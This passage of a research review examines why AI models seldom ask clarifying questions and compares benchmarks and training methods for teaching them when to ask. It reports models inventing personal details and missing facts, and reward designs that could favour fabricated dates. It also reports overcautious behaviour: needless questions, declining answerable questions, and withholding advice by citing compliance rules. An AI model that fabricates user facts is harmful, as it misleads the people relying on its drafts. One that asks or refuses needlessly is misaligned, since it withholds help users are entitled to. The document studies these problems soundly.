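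The questions come from AmbigQA, a dataset that Min and colleagues built in 2020 from real Google searches, more than half of which were ambiguous. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) notes that CLAMBER, a 2024 benchmark with a wider range of ambiguities, showed that models that are good at answering questions aren't necessarily good at clarifying them.

### Noticing without asking

Su and Cardie gave each model two tasks. In one, the model answered a question, and a second model checked whether the reply asked for clarification. In the other, it only had to decide whether the question was ambiguous. The table shows five of the ten models.

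| Model | Judged ambiguous questions ambiguous | Judged clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Every model except GPT-4 recognised between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions, but none of the ten asked about more than 4.9% of them.

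The models were worse at recognizing ambiguity than the paper's title implies, though. GPT-4o also judged 62% of the clear questions ambiguous, so if it had asked for clarification each time, most people with a clear question would have had to answer an unnecessary one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at telling clear questions from ambiguous ones but still almost never asked for clarification. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked more than any other model, but it did so about as often for clear questions as for ambiguous ones.

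The prompt included an instruction to answer directly, which may have discouraged questions. All ten models are also now old. The next section covers VagueBench, which measures how often models ask questions when given real requests.

Su and Cardie also gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages. The models answered more accurately but asked even less often. When questions were ambiguous, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. An assistant that can search a tenant's email might make the same mistake and assume the messages contain everything it needs, even though the tenant reported the boiler problem by phone.

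### What a rater can't see

Su and Cardie suspect that models answer instead of asking because training rewards replies that raters find helpful, but they don't test this. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate about a more specific cause. A rater comparing a finished answer with a question can judge the answer immediately, but the question's value depends on the answer it leads to, which the rater never sees.

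In the boiler example, the rater could read the letter with the invented date but not the accurate letter that a question would have produced. Takano's résumé experiment had a related problem, since drafts with invented qualifications scored higher for fit to the job.

The most direct evidence comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), which examines UltraFeedback, a large set of preference data rated by a model. A question appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. But these figures include every kind of question, even a closing "Would you like more examples?", so the rater may have disliked padding rather than requests for information.

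Shaikh and colleagues also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, first on example conversations and then on these preferences, saving ten versions at each stage. They had each version take the helper's turns in emotional-support conversations and checked whether it asked questions at the same points as the human helper. Training on examples had no consistent effect on this agreement. During preference training, agreement fell steadily as training went on (correlations of −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.70 for follow-up questions). Agreement also fell by around 40% in a second set of models, which had learned from ratings by people, so the problem isn't limited to ratings by models.

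The Mistral model showed no sign of asking for clarification less often after preference training, which doesn't fit the explanation. It asked in 0.5% of its turns before the training and 0.9% after, rates too low to tell apart. Its follow-up questions fell from 20% of turns to 16%, compared with 28% for the human helpers, but this drop is within the margin of error.

The follow-up figures are more relevant to drafting. Shaikh and colleagues count a question as clarification if it clears up something already said, and as a follow-up if it asks for more information. Nothing in the tenant's message is unclear, so "When did you first tell him?" would be a follow-up.

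This distinction also affects how to interpret *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), a later study of real chat logs. It reports that users asked for clarification three times as often as AI assistants did, in 6% of their turns compared with 2%. But in a comparison set where a person played the assistant, that person also asked in 2% of turns, so by this measure AI assistants ask for clarification about as often as human ones.

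The gap in follow-up questions is much larger. Users asked 15.6 times as many as the AI assistants, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The AI assistants also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, against 5% for the human assistants. One would expect both results if raters preferred full answers over follow-up questions. The comparison is rough, because the human assistants mostly handled bookings, which can't go ahead without details such as a date or a number of guests. But a repairs letter also requires specific details, so the comparison may apply better to drafting than to casual chat.

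The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ask questions. When Shaikh and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 in the 2023 study, the model asked more often but didn't get much better at choosing when. Follow-up questions rose from 11% of turns to 42%, 1.5 times the human helpers' rate. Clarifying questions became slightly more common, but they didn't come where the human helpers had asked them.

### Rating a question by what it leads to

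Zhang, Knox and Choi's method continues the conversation for one more exchange, then rates the first reply by the result.

1. The model writes seven possible first replies to a factual question: six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
2. A set of simulated users all send the same question, but each wants a different one of its known answers.
3. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question in line with the answer they want.
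4. The model reads that reply and gives a final answer.
5. Each first reply gets a score, the share of simulated users who end up with the answer they wanted. If a clarifying question and the direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

As a formula, with *k* simulated users,

*score = (1/k) × sum over users of EM(final answer, wanted answer)*

where EM, for exact match, is 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 if they aren't. The model then trains on pairs of first replies and becomes more likely to produce the higher-scoring one.

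One of their examples is "Who is the highest paid football player?" Suppose, for illustration, that five people ask this, and three mean soccer and two mean American football.

| First reply | Who gets the right answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The name of a soccer player | The three who meant soccer | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| "Do you mean soccer or American football?" | All five | 5/5 = 1 |
| "Do you mean this year or over a whole career?" | The three who meant soccer, because the model still assumes soccer | 3/5 = 0.6 |

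If the five people voted on the first replies alone, the soccer player's name would probably win, because three of them would already have what they wanted. When the next exchange also counts, the question about the sport wins. The question about the year sounds just as sensible, but it only ties with the direct answer, so it loses. The question about the sport would also lose if the model knew nothing about American football, because the model couldn't use the reply.

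Zhang, Knox and Choi tested the method on three small models. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how well the models' answers matched the ones users wanted.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, with added training on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
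| Always asks, with added training on simulated later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on examples | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses whether to ask, with added training on simulated later turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Simulating later turns scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher than rating single replies. Both methods ranked the same candidate questions, so the comparison is fair, and it shows that single-reply ratings are bad at identifying the useful ones. It doesn't show that such ratings stop models from asking, since every model in this comparison always asks.

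The models that could choose when to ask gained less. Llama 2 asked for clarification on about 56% of the questions and scored 24.3, but it would have scored 23.4 by asking on the same share chosen at random. The training seems to have taught the models what to ask much better than when to ask.

Asking also helped with questions that had only one meaning, raising Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang, Knox and Choi take this as a sign that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer in general. Another possible reason is that the simulated users could see the answer they were supposed to be looking for. The researchers discarded any reply that contained the answer, but some replies could still have hinted at it, which a real person searching for a fact couldn't do. Drafting doesn't have this problem, because the tenant knows when they phoned or can find out.

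The case for asking would be even clearer if the missing detail were a personal fact, such as a date. With thirty possible dates, an invented one would be right for one simulated user in thirty, while a question could satisfy all of them. But a letter that says "[date]" would get an exact-match score of 0, because it matches no user's date. An invented date would score slightly higher on average, so a model trained this way might learn to invent dates instead of leaving placeholders.

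The method also takes the user's time into account only when there is a tie. A question wins even if it helps only one user in a hundred. The experiment used one simulated user for each distinct answer, so rare meanings counted as much as common ones. If a user mentioned Rochester and could mean either of two cities, the method would favour asking which one, even if nine people in ten meant the one in New York.

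### Questions that make a good reply more likely

*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) had already used simulated users to teach a model what to ask. Its tasks were everyday requests for advice, which are closer to drafting than trivia questions are. GPT-4 wrote the user profiles, then wrote a reference reply to each request using the user's profile. The model in training, Mistral 7B, received only the request. There were 25,500 combinations of request and user.

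One of the users is Zara, an astrophysicist who works in the Andes and likes sailing. She asks how to prepare for a job interview. The model held ten practice conversations with another model playing Zara and asked up to three questions in each. Andukuri and colleagues kept the conversation that made the reference reply most probable:

*reward = log p(reference reply | request, conversation)*

The model then trained on the questions from that conversation and on its own final reply, and the process repeated. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's replies to the original model's in 72% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no improvement. With other models playing the users, the best results were 65% and 62%.

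This reward would increase when asking for a missing date improves the model's prediction, whether or not a rater likes questions. Suppose the reference letter says 3 November, and the model gives that date a probability of one in thirty before asking. If the tenant's answer raises the probability to nine in ten, the reward rises by log 27, or about 3.3.

The reward also encourages questions about anything else in the reference reply, relevant or not. Zara's reference reply mentions sailing as a way to relax, so asking about her hobbies would earn a reward even though she only wanted interview advice. Some of the improvement didn't depend on who the user was, because the reference replies also became more likely, though less so, when the answers came from someone else. The prompt told the model always to ask and the reward didn't penalize questions, so the training couldn't teach it when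 not to ask.

In one variation, Andukuri and colleagues trained the model on GPT-4's reference replies instead of its own final replies, and it began to make up details about the user. In one reply it advised Zara to practise her answers with "your pet python, Nimbus", although her profile mentions no snake, and it also told her that she was a writer.

The cause is that GPT-4 had read the profile, so its replies were full of details that the user never mentioned in the conversation. A model trained on such replies learns to include personal details even when it has none. The same thing could happen with a collection of real letters. Each letter contains a date, but the request paired with it may not, so the model would learn to write a date even when it hasn't been given one.

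Training on the model's own replies worked better, but the reward still had no check for unsupported claims. GPT-4 had the user's profile when it compared the final replies, so it could have detected an imaginary snake, but it was told only to pick the reply that suited the user better. In another variation, the researchers trained the model on questions alone, and it lost the ability to answer, replying with more questions after Zara had explained what she needed.

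### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, took the idea further and tested it with people who were writing documents. Their method scores a reply by simulating up to two more turns of conversation in several different ways and averaging the results. For a document, the score of a conversation is roughly

*reward = similarity to the finished document − length penalty + interactivity*

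A simulated user who has the finished document starts with a vague request and steers the assistant towards that document. The length penalty depends on how much the user has to read and write. Another model judges how well the assistant engages with the user and asks about what they need.

One of their examples shows the problem with single-reply ratings. A user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply gives complete code that also removes common words, which the user never asked for. The other asks how the user wants the function to work. A judge rating helpfulness from the replies alone preferred the code. The new reward scored the question higher because the code turned out to be wrong and the question led to code that worked. The researchers picked this single case, so it illustrates the explanation but doesn't prove it.

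The simulated document tests used 100 published articles as targets. The table compares the original model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same model told to ask questions and with one of the trained versions. Length is in tokens (words or parts of words).

| | Similarity to the target (out of 100) | Assistant's output per conversation | Interactivity (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 2,490 tokens | 46 |
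| Original model, told to ask | 35.0 | 2,180 tokens | 62 |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 2,000 tokens | 92 |

The largest gain is in interactivity, which the training rewarded directly. The documents scored only 1.8 points higher than those from a model that was simply told to ask questions.

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Among those who used CollabLLM, 57% gave their document one of the top ratings, compared with 39% for the original model. They also finished 10% faster than people using the original model and 16% faster than people using the one told to ask questions. So asking questions doesn't have to slow the whole task down, at least in a long session. Everyone had to exchange at least eight messages, so the study can't show whether someone who wants a quick letter would be as happy to answer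 questions.

Some people complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given. It also asked too much in a separate question-answering test, requesting clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions and 28% of the clear ones, compared with 15% and 4% for GPT-4o. CollabLLM therefore caught over three times as many ambiguities as GPT-4o, but it asked needlessly about six times as often.

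The study with people provides very little evidence about personal facts. To protect participants' privacy, Wu and colleagues urged them to leave out identifying details and to write about public topics or made-up stories. A personal statement written this way has few real facts for the assistant to get wrong, and nobody counted unsupported claims in any document.

An invented date would hardly lower the reward either. The reward measures similarity with BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that two texts share. A letter would still score about 0.98 out of 1 if it matched the tenant's ideal 150-word letter except for the day and month. If asking for the date raised the interactivity score by 0.1, that would add four times as much to the reward as getting the date right. The model might learn to ask, but mostly because the judge gives engaging assistants higher scores.

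The simulated users have a similar weakness. They are instructed to make occasional mistakes, such as giving a wrong date, because real people do. But a model trained with them could learn that dates from users don't matter very much.

### Discouraging needless questions

Correcting the bias against questions can easily go too far. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to decline questions it couldn't answer and explain what was missing. When declining an answerable question carried no penalty, the model handled unanswerable questions best but also declined many it could have answered. A penalty of 1 worked better than 0.5, and the model still did well on unanswerable questions. An assistant writing a letter for a tenant would overcorrect in a similar way if it asked for a date the tenant had already given.

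*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores assistants on whole conversations and takes the drawbacks of asking into account. An assistant gets 1 point if it works out what the user meant, then loses points for the length of its messages and for unhelpful behaviour, such as asking again when the meaning is already clear. Regret is the difference between this score and that of a reference strategy. On factual questions and product recommendations, models that understood users about equally well differed considerably in how efficiently they reached that understanding.

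Their penalty counts only what the assistant writes, not the user's effort in finding an answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) comes closer to measuring that effort, in software tasks. A quarter of its reward depends on whether the user could answer the questions, and another quarter on whether the answers would affect the task. The rest discourages questions that the request already answers and generic questions that would fit any task. A tenant can probably find the date of a call but may not know which part of the boiler has failed, so a similar reward would favour asking about the date.

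Yang and colleagues do without human preference ratings when they build their training data. They give the same request to several models and group the answers by meaning. If *p* is the share of answers in each group, the disagreement is

*E = −(sum over groups of p × log p)*

and a value of 0.45 or more suggests that the request is unclear. If four out of five models agreed and one gave a different answer, *E* would be 0.50, just enough to suggest a question.

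This takes little computation, but it could fail on the boiler letter. Five models might all avoid giving the date, and their letters would agree. They might also invent five different dates, and the grouping could still treat the letters as having the same meaning because everything else matches. Yang and colleagues therefore have another model check whether the request is missing anything essential, and a further model decides when the two checks disagree. For a missing personal fact, checking the request is probably more useful, since the letters can agree even if none of the models has the date of the tenant's call.

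## VagueBench: how often models ask, and how they can be trained to

VagueBench (November 2026), a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, measures how often models ask about missing parts of a request and how much information they get by asking. Researchers can test whether a model notices a gap only if they know what is missing, and real users don't list what they have left out. Zhang and colleagues therefore took complete requests and removed parts of them. Most of the requests are for advice or information rather than drafts, so the results are only indirect evidence about letters and résumés.

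### How VagueBench hides information

Zhang and colleagues started with more than 100,000 requests that users of a commercial AI assistant had agreed to let researchers use. They removed unsafe requests, greetings, test messages, requests that depended on an earlier conversation or an attached file, and requests with so little detail that none could be taken out. This left 4,930 requests, about 5% of the original set.

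Language models then split each request into goals (what the user wants done) and details (how they want it done). The average request had 1.4 goals and 4.6 details. Two graduate students did the same for 50 requests and agreed with the models' versions nearly as much as they agreed with each other.

Finally, a model stripped each request in two stages. Zhang and colleagues give this example, although their filter would have rejected it because it depends on an attached article.

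| Version | Request | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | "Help me summarize this article into five bullet points focusing on the economic implications" | Nothing |
| Goal removed | "Work on this article, five bullet points, focusing on the economic implications" | That the user wants a summary |
| Fully vague | "Help me work on this article" | The summary, the five bullet points and the focus on economics |

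On average, a request keeps 77% of its information after the first stage and 19% after the second.

During a test, a simulated user has the complete request and reveals a missing part only when the model asks about it. For example, if the model asks what to do with an article, the user says to summarise it. If the model asks something irrelevant, the user gives an unhelpful reply such as "you decide for me". The conversation ends when the model answers, when it has obtained all the missing parts, or after ten turns.

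### The three measures

The ask rate is the share of requests to which the model first replies with a question. Asking is the correct response to a vague request, and answering is the correct response to a complete one. The second measure applies only when the model asks:

*recovery per turn = (missing goals recovered + missing details recovered) ÷ turns spent asking*

The third measure, coverage, compares the final answer with the complete request:

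*coverage = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)*

*P* is the share of the answer's goals and details that belong to the complete request, and *R* is the share of the complete request that the answer covers.

Suppose the model asks two questions about the article and learns that the user wants a summary in five bullet points. It has recovered two missing parts in two turns, so recovery per turn is 1. If it then writes five bullet points about politics, the answer covers two of the three parts and adds one that the user didn't want. *P*, *R* and coverage are all 2/3.

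*P* falls when a model adds something nobody asked for, so coverage partly reflects invented content. But Zhang and colleagues report only the combined score, so a low score could mean that the model left things out, made things up, or both.

### How often models ask

None of the seven models asked on more than 11% of vague requests.

| Model | Asked when the goal was missing | Asked when fully vague | Coverage when fully vague |
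|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% | 0.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0.35 |

Each percentage comes from 250 requests, so GPT-5.4's 10.8% is 27 requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best coverage of fully vague requests even though it rarely asked, which suggests that the stronger models are better at guessing what people want. Guessing well helps a model recommend a restaurant, but it doesn't help it supply the date of a tenant's phone call.

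These are no longer the newest models. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a study of whether models can recognise AI-written text, dates GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to early 2026, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to September of that year. VagueBench doesn't cover the September models, but *AM-Bench* includes two versions of GPT-5.6, which is somewhat newer than GPT-5.4, among its agents. With three of the four programs used to run the models, agents asked in 8.5–10.7% of runs with unclear or missing information. With the fourth, they asked in 26.6%. The choice of program affected the rate more than the choice of model did.

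Zhang and colleagues also showed 100 of the vague requests to two people, who said they would ask a question in response to 96–100% of them. This probably overstates how often a human assistant would ask, because both people could also see the complete request and so knew what was missing. Someone who received only "Palo Alto Japanese food", another of the benchmark's examples, might well name a few restaurants instead.

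Models ask more often when they plainly can't give a sensible answer. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) removed the main subject from 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. GPT-oss-120B did so 31.7% of the time, roughly ten times its rate on VagueBench. The boiler letter is probably more like the restaurant request than the question about the unnamed chief, because a model can write a fluent letter without knowing when the tenant called.

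When the models answered these incomplete questions anyway, only 27 of 471 answers (5.7%) named the subject the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing, and 52% of the answers were wrong. Models hedged only 27% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions, compared with 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

The study also shows how easily scoring can penalise models for asking questions. The two raters at first marked 238 replies to incomplete questions as right or wrong answers, mostly wrong, although the replies only asked for clarification or declined to answer. Sadi and colleagues corrected the labels, but an earlier version of their study reported results based on the original ones.

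A different way of counting can make the same model appear to ask far more often. Qwen3-8B asked for clarification on 382 of 871 prompts (44%) in *Generation Space Size* (2025), compared with less than 2% on VagueBench. The prompts were different, but *Generation Space Size* also counted a prompt if any one of ten replies asked a question. A model that asked at random in 6% of its replies would score about 46% by this method.

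### Why a prompt isn't enough

Zhang and colleagues also tested a prompt that let Qwen3.5-27B ask one question at a time when necessary. The table compares the result with three other methods.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asked when the goal was missing | Asked when fully vague | Asked when complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompt allowing questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
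| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
| Trained on the best example conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

With the prompt, the model asked about complete requests slightly more often than about requests whose goal was missing. The prompt made it ask more often but hardly improved its ability to detect when a question was needed. Uncertainty of Thoughts, which plans questions by how much they might reduce the model's uncertainty, had the same problem and asked questions about more than half of the complete requests.

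*Ambig-DS* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that analyse data. When a prompt encouraged questions, the agents also asked many about fully specified tasks, mostly about style, information already in the task, or matters outside it. A stricter prompt removed most of these but also suppressed questions the agents needed to ask. More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem either. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), letting models think before writing code improved the code but didn't make them ask more.

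Models also need to learn which questions to ask. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) found that untrained models tend to ask about what the user has already mentioned, or ask generic questions that produce nothing useful. A model writing the boiler letter might ask what is wrong with the boiler rather than when the tenant reported it.

### DialogGRPO: comparing questions at the same point

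Zhang and colleagues' training method, DialogGRPO, first maps many possible conversations about each request. It then scores each question separately instead of waiting until the conversation ends.

1. The process starts from a vague request with known missing parts.
2. A separate model, GLM-5.1, proposes several questions. It can see the missing parts, but the model in training can't.
3. The simulated user answers each question. If the answer reveals something new, the conversation moves to a new point. If not, the question is a dead end, and the researchers keep it as a bad example.
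4. The process repeats from each new point. Routes that recover the same information in a different order merge, so the result is a graph rather than an ever-widening tree.
5. Each question receives a reward for what it recovers immediately and for what it makes possible later.
6. The model trains on all the questions at each point, giving more weight to those that did better than the alternatives.

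The reward for a useful question is

*reward = α × parts recovered now + average later value*

with a cap on the first term so that one very productive question can't dominate. To estimate later value, the researchers follow several routes onwards from that point in the graph. Each route is worth its final coverage minus a small penalty, λ, for every turn. A dead end receives the average later value at that point minus one penalty, because it wastes a turn.

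The comparison with the alternatives is

*advantage = (reward − average reward at this point) ÷ standard deviation of rewards at this point*

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.1, λ is 0.05, and the request is "Help me work on this article".

| Question | Parts recovered | Later value | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What should I do with it, and in what format?" | 2 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.26 |
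| "What should I do with it?" | 1 | 0.85 | 0.95 | −0.07 |
| "Who wrote it?" | 0 | – | 0.83 | −1.19 |

Each question's weight in training is *exp(advantage ÷ β)*, where β controls how strongly training favours the better questions. If β is 1, the first question has about twelve times the weight of the third. All the conversations exist before training starts, so the simulated user doesn't have to reply during training, which saves a lot of computing.

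Both parts of the reward help. Coverage fell by 0.06 to 0.07 when the reward left out later value, and the model recovered up to 0.08 fewer parts per turn without the immediate reward.

### What DialogGRPO achieved

The trained model asked on 88.4% of requests whose goal was missing, 91.2% of fully vague requests and 5.2% of complete ones. It also matched or slightly exceeded the original model on six tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge, so learning to ask didn't noticeably harm its other abilities.

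Most of this improvement didn't require comparing questions. A model trained only to imitate the highest-scoring conversations from the same graph asked questions on 82–86% of vague requests and 6.4% of complete ones. On the 250 complete requests, the two methods' counts differ by only three.

Zhang and colleagues say the comparison taught the model when not to ask, but their formula doesn't fully explain this. If every question at some point in a conversation is equally useless, each has an advantage of 0 and a weight of 1, so the formula doesn't discourage asking. The model may have learned when not to ask mainly from example conversations that end with an answer once nothing important is missing.

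Training seems to have improved how closely the model's answers follow a request, whether or not it asks anything. Coverage rose from 0.58 to 0.74 on complete requests, which the trained model nearly always answered directly, and by about the same amount, from 0.49 to 0.64, when the goal was missing. The benefit of asking is clearer for fully vague requests, where coverage rose from 0.38 to 0.67.

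The method transferred less well to AmbigQA, the set of factual questions that Su and Cardie used. After training, Qwen3.5-27B asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous questions and Gemma3-27B on 34.4%, both up from 1.1%. Judging by the combined scores, roughly two-thirds of the trained models' clarifying questions were about ambiguous items. This is only somewhat better than asking at random, since more than half of the items in AmbigQA are ambiguous. One likely reason for the weaker transfer is that VagueBench removes information from requests, while an ambiguous factual question usually looks complete.

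The habit of asking can also fail to transfer in the other direction. CollabLLM asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions in its developers' own test, but on only 3–4% of VagueBench's vague requests. DialogGRPO, with the same base model, asked on 77–82% of them. A developer who wants an assistant to ask about missing dates in letters should probably train and test it on letters.

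### CIGAsk: rewarding what the reply adds

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, present a method called CIGAsk, published in September 2026. Its name comes from counterfactual information gain, which measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

*information gain = log p(correct answer, given the reply) − log p(correct answer, without the reply)*

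In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward (past losses it can use to reduce future tax), and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. If the model asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user can reply "2019". Suppose this raises the probability of the correct figure from 0.5 to 0.95, a gain of log 1.9, or 0.64. When the model asked vaguely for "more context", the user only repeated the question, so the gain would be close to zero.

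STaR-GATE, by Andukuri and colleagues, also gave a higher reward when a conversation made a good response more probable. CIGAsk subtracts the probability of that response without the user's answer, so a question is rewarded only for what the answer added. A copy of the model that doesn't change during training calculates both probabilities. When Li and colleagues had the model being trained calculate them instead, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous questions, compared with 87% when they used the unchanging copy.

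Information gain can't teach a model to ask if it never does, so CIGAsk adds a separate reward for deciding correctly whether to ask:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

The full reward is the sum of the final answer's accuracy, the information gain multiplied by 0.3, and this bonus or penalty. The main test used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. Accuracy here means how closely the words of the answer match those of the correct one.

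| Model | Accuracy (out of 1) | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to choose | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on examples | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| The same, without information gain | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| The same, without the bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B with CIGAsk | 0.774 | 81.3% | 3.1% |

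As on VagueBench, a prompt alone made the model ask more often when it didn't need to than when it did. The bonus accounts for most of the increase in asking, while information gain mainly makes the questions more useful.

Removing the bonus also roughly doubled the share of questions that failed. In the most common failure, the model asked a question and then wrote a plausible reply itself instead of waiting for the user's. A model that did this while drafting a letter would still be inventing the missing fact.

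Because only about 16% of the questions in PACIFIC are ambiguous, the Qwen model's 26% rate of asking on clear questions means that most of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. Out of 100 questions, it would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. The Gemma model would ask for clarification on about 13 ambiguous questions and fewer than 3 clear ones.

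*HiL Bench*, a set of coding and database tasks, exposes this problem with a score that combines the share of an agent's questions that were useful with the share of gaps they resolved. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%. A similar calculation for PACIFIC, counting each request once, gives 54% for the Qwen model and 82% for the Gemma model, even though the Qwen model catches more of the ambiguous questions.

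The reward could work well for missing facts in letters. As with STaR-GATE's reward, a question about the date would score highly, because the tenant's reply would make the right date much more probable. But CIGAsk has been tested only on question answering. It also needs a label showing whether each question is ambiguous and a correct answer, and a letter has no single correct wording. Removing details from complete requests, as VagueBench does, could at least provide the labels.

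The method also depends on the simulated user giving sensible replies. When a small, weak model played the user, the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous questions. Li and colleagues checked eight of the weak model's replies and found only one that matched what the user was supposed to want.

### How well VagueBench fits drafting

Only 4.4% of the requests behind VagueBench ask the assistant to create or generate something. Nearly half seek advice or analysis, and another 31% seek information. If the test set has the same mix, about 11 of its 250 complete requests ask the assistant to create something, and some of those may be for stories or game ideas rather than letters.

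The selection rules make personal facts even rarer. They exclude a bare "Help me write an email" because it contains too little to remove, and they exclude requests that expose private information. The tenant's short message about the boiler might also contain too little, and a complete version with names, an address and the date of a call might expose private information. Many of the remaining details are preferences, such as a format, a focus or a private room in a restaurant, so a low ask rate on VagueBench is less worrying than the same rate would be for missing dates.

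VagueBench also treats every missing detail as equally important. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, illustrate the problem with an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would reveal something about them but wouldn't help the agent choose, while asking when they need to arrive might. Their training method therefore compares how well a task turns out when the agent asks and when it carries on without asking.

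One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows the difference. A user wants short-term stocks to buy on Monday, and the trained model asks three questions, including one about how much risk the user will accept. It then gives general advice and says that compliance rules prevent it from naming any stocks. The model recovered information at every turn, but the user wanted promising sectors or specific stocks and got little in return for answering.

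The simulated user is also too helpful. It always has the missing detail and gives it when the model asks, whereas a tenant may misremember the date, ignore the question or have to search through old calls. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are probably an upper bound. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) is more realistic because it includes users whose replies are vague, contradictory or off the point.

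Agents can do much better with simulated users than with real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people took the place of simulated customers in a customer service test. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers, who were more cooperative and gave more information at once. VagueBench's simulated user at least doesn't give too much information at once, because it never volunteers any. People may also stop answering, as participants in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) did sooner than expected.

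VagueBench's most serious limitation for drafting is that it counts any first reply other than a question as wrong on a vague request. A letter with "[date]" in it would fail, and so would a complete draft followed by a question, because the judge classifies both as answers. Yet OpenAI typically advises attempting the task and mentioning what else would help, so an assistant that followed this advice perfectly could have an ask rate of zero.

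Coverage would distinguish between these replies better. Suppose a letter needs five details and the tenant has supplied three.

| What the assistant does | Correct details | Invented details | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents the other two | 3 of 5 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Leaves two placeholders | 3 of 5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Asks, and uses both answers | 5 of 5 | 0 | 1.00 |

This assumes that the checker counts an invented detail as an addition and a placeholder as an omission. The order is sensible, although coverage doesn't measure the time it takes to answer a question or the possibility that the tenant fills in the placeholders correctly. The ask rate scores the first two replies as equally bad and doesn't measure what the model writes after asking. That later writing matters because, in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had answered questions checked less carefully.

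Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, offer a more flexible way to score replies. Their model can guess, ask, or answer several possible readings at once, and its reward is

*reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × words in the final answer*

The prompt tells the model the values of α, the penalty for asking a question, and β, the penalty for using more words. If someone asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, without specifying the men's or women's team, the model should ask which team they mean when α is low, give both figures when β is low, and guess when both are high. Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, so a question that would raise expected accuracy by 30 points is better than a guess whenever α is below 30.

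This would let a developer penalize questions more heavily when a user is in a hurry. But it was designed for factual questions, where the model can list the possible answers. For the boiler letter, the model would have to list every date the tenant might have called. A placeholder would be much shorter, but it would get no credit for accuracy, as with Zhang, Knox and Choi's exact-match score.

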